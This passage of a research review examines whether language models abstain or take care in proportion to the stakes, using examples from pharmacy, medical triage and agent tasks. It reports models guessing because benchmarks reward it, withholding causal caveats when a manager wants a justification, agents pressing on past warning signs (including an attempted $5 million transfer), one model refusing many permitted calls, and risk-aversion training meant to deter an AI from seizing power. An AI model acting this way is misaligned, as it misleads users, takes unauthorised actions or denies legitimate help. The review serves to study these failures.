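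More general tests need even more marked answers. Afrin and Shihab devised one that raises an alarm only when a recalibrated score must be off by more than 10 points on average. With 1,024 marked answers, it caught 13% of the cases that were off by that much. Checking every week also makes a false alarm more likely. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) provides cut-offs whose guarantee holds at every point as marked answers accumulate. Its extension to new settings assumes that the deployer already knows the weights that relate old cases to new ones.

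A system's clearance should be withdrawn after its prompt or model changes, because the old cut-off may no longer keep errors within budget. When Salem and colleagues changed Qwen's prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning and kept the old cut-off, errors rose from 7% to 20%, twice the 10% budget. A new cut-off brought errors back to 7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. A more formal wording of the prompt had almost no effect, so it's hard to tell in advance which edits matter. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run also calls for a new cut-off. After the researchers compressed Gemma and reset its cut-off, it stayed within budget, but its coverage fell from 29% to 6%.

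The safe policy is to treat each new model or prompt as untested. For an error budget of 1 in 1,000, each change then requires at least another 250 hours of marking. A chain whose supplier updates the model every month would spend at least 3,000 hours a year on marking. The chain would do better to stay on one version for as long as the supplier offers it, and to test the next version before switching.

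### Rare cases with high stakes

All of these repairs work best for common cases, and the most dangerous questions are often uncommon. One likely reason is that people build routines around dangers they meet often. Pharmacists know the notorious drug pairs and their software flags them, so either can catch a mistake about one. A question about a transplant patient on an unusual drug has fewer protections, and the model was probably trained on less text about it. But some common combinations are dangerous too, such as the blood thinner warfarin with ibuprofen.

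The experiments above don't measure how strong the tendency is. Salem and colleagues grouped questions by difficulty and subject, and Zollo and colleagues varied language and question set, but neither recorded how much harm a wrong answer would do, so their results don't show that high-stakes questions are rarer than others or that models get them wrong more often.

If the tendency holds, an average error rate does not show most of the danger. Suppose 1% of questions concern transplant patients, the system is wrong on 15% of those and 3% of the rest, and the penalty ratio is 1,000 for transplant patients and 8 for everyone else. The overall error rate is 3.1%. Transplant questions contribute 1.5 to the expected loss per question and all other questions contribute 0.24, so 1% of the questions account for 86% of the expected loss.

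A random sample of 1,000 questions would include about 10 on transplant patients. Even if the system got all 10 right, its error rate on them could be as high as 26%. Salem and colleagues give a group its own cut-off only if it has at least 30 marked cases, so under HG-CRC these patients would get the cut-off for some broader group, whose average may understate their risk. The chain can search its records for transplant patients and mark 300 of their questions, which takes 25 hours. A random sample would need 30,000 questions to include that many. But the chain can only search for dangers someone has thought of, so a patient with an unlisted condition still gets the cut-off meant for everyone else.

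## Whether models adjust when told the cost of a mistake

A pharmacy chain that can't mark enough answers to set a separate cut-off for transplant patients could instead state in the prompt how bad a mistake would be and let the model decide when to abstain. Researchers test this approach by giving a model questions along with the points for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The model may answer or abstain. If it takes the penalty into account, it should abstain more often as the penalty rises.

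Wang and colleagues ran this test, which they call RiskEval, on ten models from 2025, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama. The prompt gave a penalty ratio λ of up to 100 but not the threshold λ/(1+λ), which is 99% when λ is 100. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions written by experts), GPQA Diamond (graduate science) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

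The models abstained about as rarely at high penalties as at low ones. Their stated confidence didn't change either, which is appropriate because a harsher penalty doesn't make an answer less likely to be right. But they didn't use that confidence to decide when to abstain. On GPQA, GPT-5-nano's average confidence was 68%, so it should have abstained almost every time at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 91%. Its choices matched its stated confidence in 0.5% of cases. Explicitly telling the models to base their decisions on their confidence made almost no difference.

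Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' own choices about whether to answer with a rule that takes a few lines of code. The rule keeps the answer if the stated confidence is above the threshold and otherwise abstains. The table shows scores for two of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ so that they can be averaged across penalties, and always abstaining would score 0.

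| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own choices | Score with the threshold in code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| Qwen3-Next-Thinking | 94% | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The code recovered nearly the whole loss for GPT-5-nano and about half of it for Qwen, which was right on roughly 12% of questions though its stated confidence was 94%. But neither model did better than a system that never answers, and GPT-5-nano's score came close to zero mostly because its low confidence made the code abstain on nearly every question. On the easy GSM8K problems, the code made GPT-5-nano's results slightly worse because the model was right about 97% of the time but its stated confidence was only 81%. The rule limits the damage from bad decisions, but it can't compensate for inaccurate confidence figures.

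### Too many answers and too many refusals

On an exam that penalizes wrong answers, a model must answer the question, judge how likely its answer is to be right, and decide whether answering is worth the risk. Wu and colleagues tested six models from 2024 to find out which of these steps fails. In one condition, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best, but the models refused only 6% to 42% of GPQA questions. In another, a right answer earned a point and a wrong one lost nothing, so answering was always best, but the models still refused some questions.

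The same models did much better when the researchers replaced the science questions with a plain gamble that had the same payoffs. When refusing was always best, they refused 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently do the arithmetic, but often didn't apply it to their own answers. In one sample, a model that was 95% sure of its answer declined to give it because the possible loss of 8 points seemed too large compared with a gain of 1. Answering would have gained 0.55 points on average (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8).

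Wu and colleagues therefore split the exam into three requests, one for each task, and passed each result to the next. These are average GPQA scores for the six models, where 1 is perfect and always refusing scores 0.

| Prompt | Gain 1, lose 8 | Gain 8, lose 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring not mentioned | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Scoring stated | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Three steps in one request | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Three separate requests | −1.31 | 0.36 |

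Stating the scoring rule barely helped, and listing the three steps in a single request helped only slightly more. Making a separate request for each step cut the loss at high stakes by almost two thirds, though the average score stayed well below zero. At low stakes, separate requests lowered scores slightly because the models refused too often.

### Being told the threshold instead

One study seems to contradict these results. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the threshold itself. They told it to rate its confidence silently from 0 to 100, answer a four-option question if the rating was above the threshold, and otherwise ask for an expert system's advice. As they raised the threshold from 0 to 100 in steps of 10, GPT-4o abstained more often.

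The researchers also showed that a model's confidence causally affects whether it abstains. They found a pattern in the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B that separates confident answers from unconfident ones, and added or subtracted it while the model ran. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when pushed hardest toward low confidence, and 7% of the time when pushed hardest toward high confidence.

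But GPT-4o did not follow the threshold accurately. In the rule that Kumaran and colleagues fitted to its choices, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when the stated threshold was about 1.8 times its confidence, minus 98 percentage points. A threshold of 10% therefore worked like one of about 60%, and a threshold of 46% worked like one of about 80%. Above 82%, GPT-4o was more likely to abstain than to answer even when it was completely confident. At the 10% threshold it should never have abstained, because even a blind guess has a better than 10% chance of being right.

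These findings are compatible, because a model can use its confidence to choose which questions to skip and still fail to change how many it skips when the stakes change. There is only weak evidence that the extra step of deriving a threshold from a penalty explains the difference between GPT-4o's behaviour here and the flat results in RiskEval. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 a rule that stated the threshold, and a small comparison with a rule that stated penalties instead suggested similar performance. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% each still scored worse than it would have by always abstaining.

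Smaller models may not respond to a stated threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, used the same rule on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points, when it should have raised it. Moon then added a line telling the models to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", and abstention at a 75% threshold rose from 20% to 91%. But even with that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Someone who compared results with and without the line at only one threshold could easily have concluded that the models had become careful about the stakes.

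Abstention had little room to rise above 91%, but Moon found that it changed almost as little in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold when the prompt also gave the probability that their answer was right. When they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points. This looks like the failure that Wu and colleagues found, in which models can handle a bet unless it is on their own answers.

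In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026), the wording of the instruction also mattered more than the size of the penalty. Kim and Jung removed the right option from mathematics questions that the models had reliably solved, so abstaining was always correct. GPT-5-mini still picked a wrong option about 13% of the time, whether the penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 points. Without an explicit instruction to abstain when no option is valid, the rate was 23.5%. The flat response to the penalty is weak evidence, because a model that notices the missing answer should abstain at any penalty. The effect of the instruction is stronger evidence, because Gemini 3.0 Flash's rate fell from 31% to 9% when it was told to abstain if no option was valid, which it could have worked out for itself.

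Wording and the choice of model probably explain more of the disagreement between studies than the extra step of converting a penalty into a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues' prompt, for example, produced almost no abstention in Gemma until they tried 20 rephrasings and kept the one that worked best at the 100% threshold.

Nobody seems to have published results from these tests for the leading models of autumn 2026. The newest commercial model in any of them is Claude Sonnet 5, which Kim and Jung tested at only one penalty. The AA-Omniscience results showed that current models differ widely in how often they guess by default, but not whether a model guesses less when told that a mistake could kill a patient. The four frontier models responded better than the small open models, which gives some reason to expect that newer models will respond better still.

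### Scoring that rewards guessing

The best-known explanation for this behaviour is that developers reward it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares models to students facing hard exam questions. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. A developer who chooses between versions of a model by accuracy will tend to pick the one that guesses. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more questions right than GPT-5-mini, but it answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong.

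The later paper by Kalai and colleagues tests how scoring affects the incentive to fix the problem. The four frontier models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy, so the safer system would have dropped on an ordinary leaderboard. When the prompt stated the penalty for wrong answers and the score included it, the same check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. The researchers want existing benchmarks to state their scoring rules this way, at several penalties, so that a model can't do well by always guessing or always abstaining.

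This explains convincingly why models guess by default, but it explains less fully why a number in the prompt has so little effect. Moon's models readily abstained once a single line invited them to, so a fixed habit of guessing can't be the whole problem. Training may have often rewarded models for following instructions about the form of a reply, and hardly ever for acting on a penalty.

### Training with a penalty for errors

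If rewards cause the problem, a developer can change them. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) first confirmed that prompts were not enough. Eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically abstained on under 1% of questions, even when the prompt set a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer. The paper then proposed Reinforced Hesitation, which changes the rewards used when a model is trained on problems with checkable answers. Such training usually gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Reinforced Hesitation still gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", but gives −λ for a wrong answer.

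Researchers trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth, and gave each copy a different penalty, λ, for wrong answers. The copy with no penalty answered every puzzle and was right 84% of the time. With λ at 1, the model abstained on about 20% of puzzles, mostly hard ones, and was right on 95% of the rest. With λ at 10, it abstained on about 40% and was right on more than 99% of the rest. With λ at 20, it stopped answering.

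One moderately cautious model might serve a fairly wide range of stakes, at least on puzzles like those Mohamadi and colleagues used, although they conclude that each level of risk needs its own model. When they scored the models with a penalty of 20, the copy trained without a penalty got −2.36 per puzzle, the copy trained with a penalty of 5 got 0.55, and the copy trained with a penalty of 10 got 0.56. The published scores also imply that the copy trained with a penalty of 5 would get about 0.60 when scored with a penalty of 10, slightly more than the copy trained for that penalty.

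Another test passed each puzzle from the most cautious model to the next until one answered. This got 88% of the puzzles right with an average of 2.2 attempts, but 11.5% of the answers were wrong because the last model in the chain always guesses. A dispensing machine would have to stop before that model and call the pharmacist.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) helps explain why the harshest penalty produced a model that never answers. In that paper, a model was initially right on 70% of the problems it answered, so answering and abstaining would score equally well on average at a penalty of 0.70/0.30, or about 2.3. At a penalty of 2.9, the model had to be right 75% of the time for answering to score as well as abstaining. Its accuracy passed that level within 40 training steps, and it went on answering 94% of problems. At a penalty of 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy but never got above 80%, and it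 stopped answering within 80 steps. A penalty of 20 requires 95%, so the puzzle model may have stopped answering for the same reason. When training a model for very high stakes, it would probably be better to raise the penalty gradually as accuracy improves, though neither paper tests this.

Fixing the penalty for a wrong answer during training also fixes the confidence threshold below which a model should abstain. *TIAR* (2026) points out that the common reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer makes abstaining worthwhile only when confidence is below 50%, whatever the model is later used for. The student, the pharmacist and the dispensing machine would then need three models, unless one model could learn to take the threshold from the prompt.

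Moon tried to teach OLMo 3 7B to do that, using examples at thresholds of 50% and 90%. The trained model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on examples at four thresholds answered 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, which is at least the right order. But when Moon added a request to keep the reply to a few words, each version answered about 93% of questions at the 75% threshold. A deployer who asks for short replies could therefore remove most of the model's caution by accident.

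### From small gambles to enormous ones

Developers can let a model practise on mistakes that do little harm, but not on real disasters. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (ICML 2026 workshop), Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues examined whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to very high ones. They studied caution about money and other resources, not about wrong answers. They were interested in this because it might lead an AI with bad goals to prefer a modest, fairly certain payment for cooperating with people to a long shot at seizing everything.

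Researchers trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 to choose like an agent that values x dollars at −e^(−0.01x). Such an agent treats a 50% chance of $100 as worth about $38, less than its average payout of $50. They then offered the model choices with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option 2% of the time. Training it to imitate worked answers raised this to about 70%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity raised it to 39%.

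A rise from 2% to 70% is substantial, but the authors say it isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. The test may also be easier than the 98 orders of magnitude make it seem. Under the target formula, $1,000 is worth almost exactly as much as a trillion dollars, so at huge stakes the right choice is nearly always the option more likely to pay. A model could learn to pick the more likely prize and ignore its size.

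A change in format can be a bigger obstacle than a change in size. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, applied the same training methods to newer Qwen and Gemma models, then removed the menu of options and asked the models to divide a budget freely. Models trained on menus often put the whole budget on the gamble. The researchers also wrote a description of a risk-averse character and trained the models to behave as if they had always been given that description. Across several changes of format, the two Qwen models trained this way chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for the earlier methods. On the Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma also became too cautious and turned down gambles that the target agent would have taken.

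### Keeping the threshold outside the model

Neither prompts nor training reliably make a model follow a threshold, so the remaining option is to have the model report a probability and let ordinary software compare it with the threshold. Moon tested this on the 12 small models. The software prompted each model to judge whether its own answer was correct, took the probability the model gave to "yes", corrected it using answers already marked right or wrong, and kept the answer only if the corrected probability was above the threshold. The table compares this method with the prompt that invited the models to write "I abstain".

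| Threshold | Answered, prompt only | Right when answering | Answered, threshold in software | Right when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 46% | 71% |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 17% | 82% |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | 4% | 89% |

The software answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, which the models couldn't do on their own. Its benefit is clearest at 50%, where the prompt made the models withhold many answers worth giving. At 75% Moon couldn't tell which approach scored better, and at 90% both scored about the same as never answering. These models were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer them all, so they had few answers good enough for a 90% threshold, and a stronger model would have more to gain.

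The correction is necessary. Without it, OLMo 3 lost an average of 0.89 points per question at the 75% threshold, where a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3. Fitting the correction on 100 marked answers reduced the loss to 0.04, and using 200 turned it into a gain of 0.02. Distribution shift is also a problem. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia and applied it to another about more obscure subjects, the model answered 29% of questions at the 75% threshold and scored worse than if it had always abstained.

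For the pharmacy chain, this means leaving the penalty out of the prompt, or at least not relying on it, and putting λ in the software that reads the model's confidence. A few hundred marked answers are enough for a useful correction. But the software needs a value of λ for every request, and a customer who types the names of two drugs into a chatbot doesn't supply one.

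## Whether models can recognise the stakes for themselves

When a request doesn't specify λ, the model could try to infer it. It would have to notice that a mistake could do serious harm, judge roughly how much, and change its behaviour in the right direction. A model can succeed at one step and fail at the next. Suppose someone asks about two drugs and mentions that she has both in her hand. The model could miss the danger, notice it but underrate it, or judge it correctly but respond by sounding more reassuring.

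### Noticing that a request is high-stakes

Models often have the information needed for the first step. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. The probes flag conversations whose text suggests that the model's output could have serious real-world consequences.

GPT-4o wrote the training examples by inventing situations and composing messages to fit them in many tones and languages. It rated the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, and its confidence in each rating. The researchers dropped messages rated 4 to 7 and those with a confidence below 8. They tested the probes on six outside collections, including medical text and requests that involve software tools. GPT-4o labelled these the same way, and the researchers removed the ambiguous cases and balanced the rest so that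 half were high-stakes. People who labelled some of the messages largely agreed with GPT-4o.

The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on the outside collections. Medium-sized language models did about as well when asked to judge the same conversations, but they needed about a million times more computation. A probe needs little computation because it reads activity that the model has already computed.

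That 0.91 is probably too optimistic, because the test leaves out the middle of the scale. One training example is a complaint about negligence at a construction site that endangers everyone, and another is about a group that can't decide where to have dinner. Telling those apart is much easier than deciding whether a question about two drugs comes from a patient.

Real traffic also contains far fewer high-stakes messages than the balanced test did. When the cut-off was set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations by mistake, the best probe caught about 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught about 55%. Suppose 1,000 of a chatbot's 100,000 messages are high-stakes. The probe would catch 430 of them, miss 570 and raise 990 false alarms, so about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using the probe as a first filter that sends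 uncertain cases to a larger model. They also found that as few as 32 labelled messages from the setting where it would be used improved the probe.

Single words could mislead the probe. It flagged someone who had picked up a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", and stopped when the researchers deleted "emergency". It could also miss a request for advice on "responsible money laundering", and a phrase like "minor wound" sometimes lowered the score of a serious case. "High-stakes" here covers both the harm of helping someone like a money launderer and the harm of a wrong answer, but λ measures only the second. A pharmacy chain that wanted a probe for λ would have to label its own messages by how much harm a wrong answer would do.

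### Judging how high: health emergencies

Health chatbots provide the best evidence on the second step, because telling someone how soon to see a doctor means judging how bad it would be to wait. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had asked a chatbot for health information in the past year, and 41% of those users said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

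OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variants. It had to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department. It chose the 24-to-48-hour option in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies. Its advice was also too urgent for 65% of the patients who could have stayed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

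The 33 misses came from only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack (28) and a dangerous complication of diabetes (5). In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the system missed none of 128. In the asthma case, it identified the patient's carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing but underestimated the danger, reasoning that he was "still speaking in full sentences".

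The 52% figure attracted a lot of attention, but it is fragile because the prompt made the system pick a letter and forbade clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues varied the format in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), giving one standard version of each of the 60 cases to six frontier models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself.

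| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right on all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 82% | 17% |
| A patient's | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| A patient's | One letter | 84% | 21% |

The models looked worst on emergencies when they could answer freely, but all of those misses were advice to see a doctor the same day, which the scale counts as "24 to 48 hours". In 60% of the free-text answers, the advice to seek more urgent care depended on something the patient was supposed to check or report. A test with one message and one reply can't show whether such conditional advice works. The emergency figures come from only four cases, so neither 17% nor 50% is a good estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies in general.

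*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), but 97% of all their errors overestimated it. On cases that needed an assessment within a week, they were right only 20% of the time.

A chatbot that sent everybody to the emergency department would miss no emergencies, so the low miss rate alone doesn't show good judgment. Some of the excess urgency may still be sensible. If missing an emergency is 20 times as bad as a needless visit, the cost-loss rule recommends the visit whenever the chance of an emergency is above 5%, and this test would count most of those visits as errors. But the chatbots' confidence didn't help identify the mistakes, because it was "high" in 96% of ratings, including all 23 missed emergencies.

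Miss rates also vary between models. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk cases too low, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. These models gave overly urgent advice in only 5% to 7% of all cases, so models don't inevitably lean strongly toward urgency.

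### Changing behaviour in the right direction

A model can recognise the stakes and still respond to them badly. *CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) gave 12 models dilemmas about honesty, autonomy and confidentiality in medicine, law, finance and national security. Each dilemma had a low-stakes and a high-stakes version, written so that professional rules required the same action in both. A model that simply followed the rules would score the same on both versions.

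The models acted appropriately 83.4% of the time at low stakes and 93.7% at high stakes, which suggests they took more care when it mattered, but the difference varied widely. In 43 of the 144 combinations of model, profession and value, the low-stakes and high-stakes rates differed by more than 20 percentage points. The high-stakes rate was higher in 38 of these and lower in 5.

The medical cases suggest why. When the question was whether to tell a patient something, Llama 3.1 70B acted appropriately every time at high stakes and 9% of the time at low stakes, although the duty to be open was the same. When the question was whether to keep a patient's secret, 10 of the 12 models did worse at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 93% to 30%. In both sets, the models seem to disclose more as the situation gets more serious. This is right when the rule calls for openness and wrong when it calls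 for silence, so the models are reacting to the stakes without working out what the stakes require. (Other AI models judged the answers, and no professional checked the rules. The overall gap stayed between 9 and 11 points whichever judge the researchers used.)

Choices about money give a cleaner measure of how models respond to higher stakes. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Rethink Priorities offered models a choice between a sure sum and a coin flip, and varied the sure sum to find where each model switched. The coin flip's average payout ranged from $10 to $10 million. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of the average payout to avoid the smallest gamble and about 15% to avoid the largest, so they would take a sure $8.5 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The share rose from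 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It hardly changed for two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick.

The four frontier models respond to stakes that appear as a number in the question, but much less to stakes they have to gather from a story. When similar gambles were put into realistic settings such as medicine, farming and public transport, most of the newer models chose almost exactly as they did with bare numbers. Among replies that took the option with the higher average, the share that never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This is the more worrying result for inferring λ, because a customer who doesn't state the stakes can only reveal them through her story.

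Opus 5 was the main exception, and was strongly cautious in 6 of the 13 stories. When asked to invest public school teachers' pensions, it identified the riskier fund as having the higher average return but rejected it because retirees couldn't recover from a shortfall.

A cautious answer may also come from habit. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play a coin-flipping game with an infinite average payout. Like people, most named a small sum, with a median of $10. The researchers then capped the game at 20 tosses, which removes the largest prizes and should make it worth less, but 26 of the 28 models bid $21, the exact average payout of the capped game. The cautious first bids therefore didn't come from a stable way of weighing risk.

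Models can even become less cautious when someone is about to act on the answer. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, showed four models correlations between the use of AI at companies and results such as lower labour costs. None of the data could establish that AI was the cause. When asked to examine the correlations academically, the models pointed out specific problems, such as other changes made at the same time, in 92% to 100% of replies. When asked for advice to present at a management meeting, they did so in 7% to 18%.

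The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the academic prompt included an instruction to consider causal relationships and the practical one didn't. But replies also varied among the practical prompts. When a manager asked how to judge whether to adopt AI, the models mentioned causal problems in 34 of 40 replies. In the other five scenarios, where the manager wanted a recommendation or a way to justify one, they did so in 1 of 200. Asking them to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the rate to between 73% and 100%, so the models could identify the problems but hadn't mentioned them. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a related finding by Jackson and colleagues that models explain probabilities less often when a scenario is more severe or the user sounds anxious.

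Developers' written rules can only take effect through the same three steps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Spec its "formal framework for model behavior". Anthropic's counterpart, Claude's constitution (January 2026), relies on high-level principles instead of prescribing an action for every situation. A principle such as "take more care when the stakes are high" leaves the model to decide when they are high and what taking care involves. In Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's main experiment, which kept the stakes fixed in its standard cases, the 12 models acted appropriately 96% of the time. They mostly had the rules right, but made more errors when the seriousness of the case changed.

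### Whether agents check before they act

An agent that cancels flights or deletes files can do harm that a later message can't repair. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should carry out one and refuse or ask about the other. A pair counts only if the model gets both tasks right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%.

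The agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They correctly held back in 59% of the tasks that involved such actions and 62% of those that only asked for a report. In 74% of the failures where the warning sign appeared partway through the task, the agent saw it and carried on. Three models tried to send a bank transfer of $5 million, which failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

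Newer models do much better on at least one narrow test. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do things like cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when there might be two reservations under that name. The table shows how often the agents acted without asking. The newest models are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 astra and GPT-6.1 sol.

| Reservations | What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Newest models |
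|---|---|---|---|
| One | The reservation | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | One, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| Two | One, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both | 20% | 0% |

When the search reported a second reservation without showing it, the newest models always looked it up and never cancelled on a guess. This is an improvement over the earlier agents, most of which could report the count when asked but often acted anyway. But when nothing hinted at another reservation, even the newest models cancelled almost every time (second row). The table doesn't show that the note in the third row also stopped the newest models unnecessarily in most cases where only one reservation existed.

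### When the stakes lie outside the conversation

The second row also points to the main objection to having models infer the stakes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues prove that if an agent cannot tell from anything it can look up whether one record matches or two, it must act equally often in both cases until it asks. By the same reasoning, a model cannot infer λ from the message when the student, the pharmacist and the dispensing machine send identical words. The harm happens after the answer leaves the conversation, when someone swallows the pills or forwards the text to a relative.

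Users can't always supply the missing information. A patient with worsening asthma may not know that it is an emergency, and people around him may play it down. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark from family or friends minimising the symptoms, ChatGPT Health's advice on borderline cases changed in 13% of responses, compared with 3% without the remark. About half of these changes were toward less urgent care. Users also misstate facts. In the reservation test, adding "There is only one" to the request made agents more likely to cancel when the search count was two. Among agents that reliably acted on a single record, the cancellation rate rose from 65% to 78%.

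When the stakes are unclear, a model can ask about them, assume the worst, or state the conditions under which its answer is good enough. Suppose 100 people ask whether two drugs are safe together, and the model estimates a 90% chance that they are. For 95 of them, a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good (λ = 1). The other five are about to take the drugs, and for them a wrong answer does 99 times as much harm as a right answer does good (λ = 99). If a right answer is worth 1, answering gains an average of 0.8 for each of the 95 and loses an average of 9 for each of the five.

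| Policy | What happens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | All 100 act on the answer | 31 |
| Assume the worst | The model declines all 100 | 0 |
| Ask first | The question costs each person 0.1, and one of the five gives a misleading reply | 57 |
| State conditions | Two of the five ignore a warning to check with a pharmacist first | 58 |

Stating conditions and asking both do well here, but only because most of the five respond sensibly. If four of the five gave misleading replies, asking would do slightly worse than answering everyone. Assuming the worst does better than answering everyone only when more than about 8 of the 100 are going to take the drugs, so it is a reasonable policy for a service used mainly by patients but a poor one for a general chatbot.

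**Asking** takes time and gives people a reason to lie, since someone who has learned that "it's for an essay" gets an answer will say it again. A question works better when the reply is easy to verify. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the search returned that customer first, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. With a tool that asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, the share of completed tasks stayed close to what it had been before the second customer was added. A chatbot has no similar record for checking what someone intends to do with an answer about drugs.

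Assuming the worst leads to needless refusals. In the reservation test, a prompt line limiting agents to what the user had authorised cut mistaken cancellations from 54% to 9% when the search counted two records, but it also cut legitimate ones by more than 20 points for most agents. Claude Opus 5.5 may show the same problem. Mikaelson and colleagues had to exclude it from their analysis because it refused so many calls, including 33% of those about realistic choices affecting people and up to a third in some sets of bare gambles. Its predecessor, Opus 5, refused none of 17,750 calls. The refusals don't seem to reflect a judgment about stakes, since the rate in one task was 89% when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% when it described the safe option first. A safety filter produced the refusals with no stated reason, so the cause is unclear.

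**Stating conditions** is the most attractive default for a chatbot because it doesn't delay users or withhold anything from them. Models rarely do it unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), only 27 of 471 answers to questions with missing context named an assumption or pointed out what was missing, and 52% of the answers that guessed were wrong. Models seem to state more conditions when answering health questions, as the free-text triage answers showed. But the reader then has to judge whether a condition applies. The advice "See a doctor tomorrow, or go now if your breathing gets worse" helps only people who can tell whether their breathing has worsened. *CARE-Bench* also warns that ambiguous advice about seeking care can mislead people in both directions.

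The pharmacy chain can judge the stakes better than the model because it knows where each request comes from. It can set a high λ for everything its dispensing machines send and a lower one for its public chatbot, in line with the uses it says the system is fit for. A probe can then raise λ when a message to the chatbot looks dangerous. It shouldn't be able to lower λ for the machines, because a harmless-sounding phrase would then be enough to release a drug. A false alarm from the probe leads to a call to the pharmacist, and if the probe misses a dangerous message, the customer still gets the level of caution the chain chose for the chatbot.

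## Stating which uses a system is fit for

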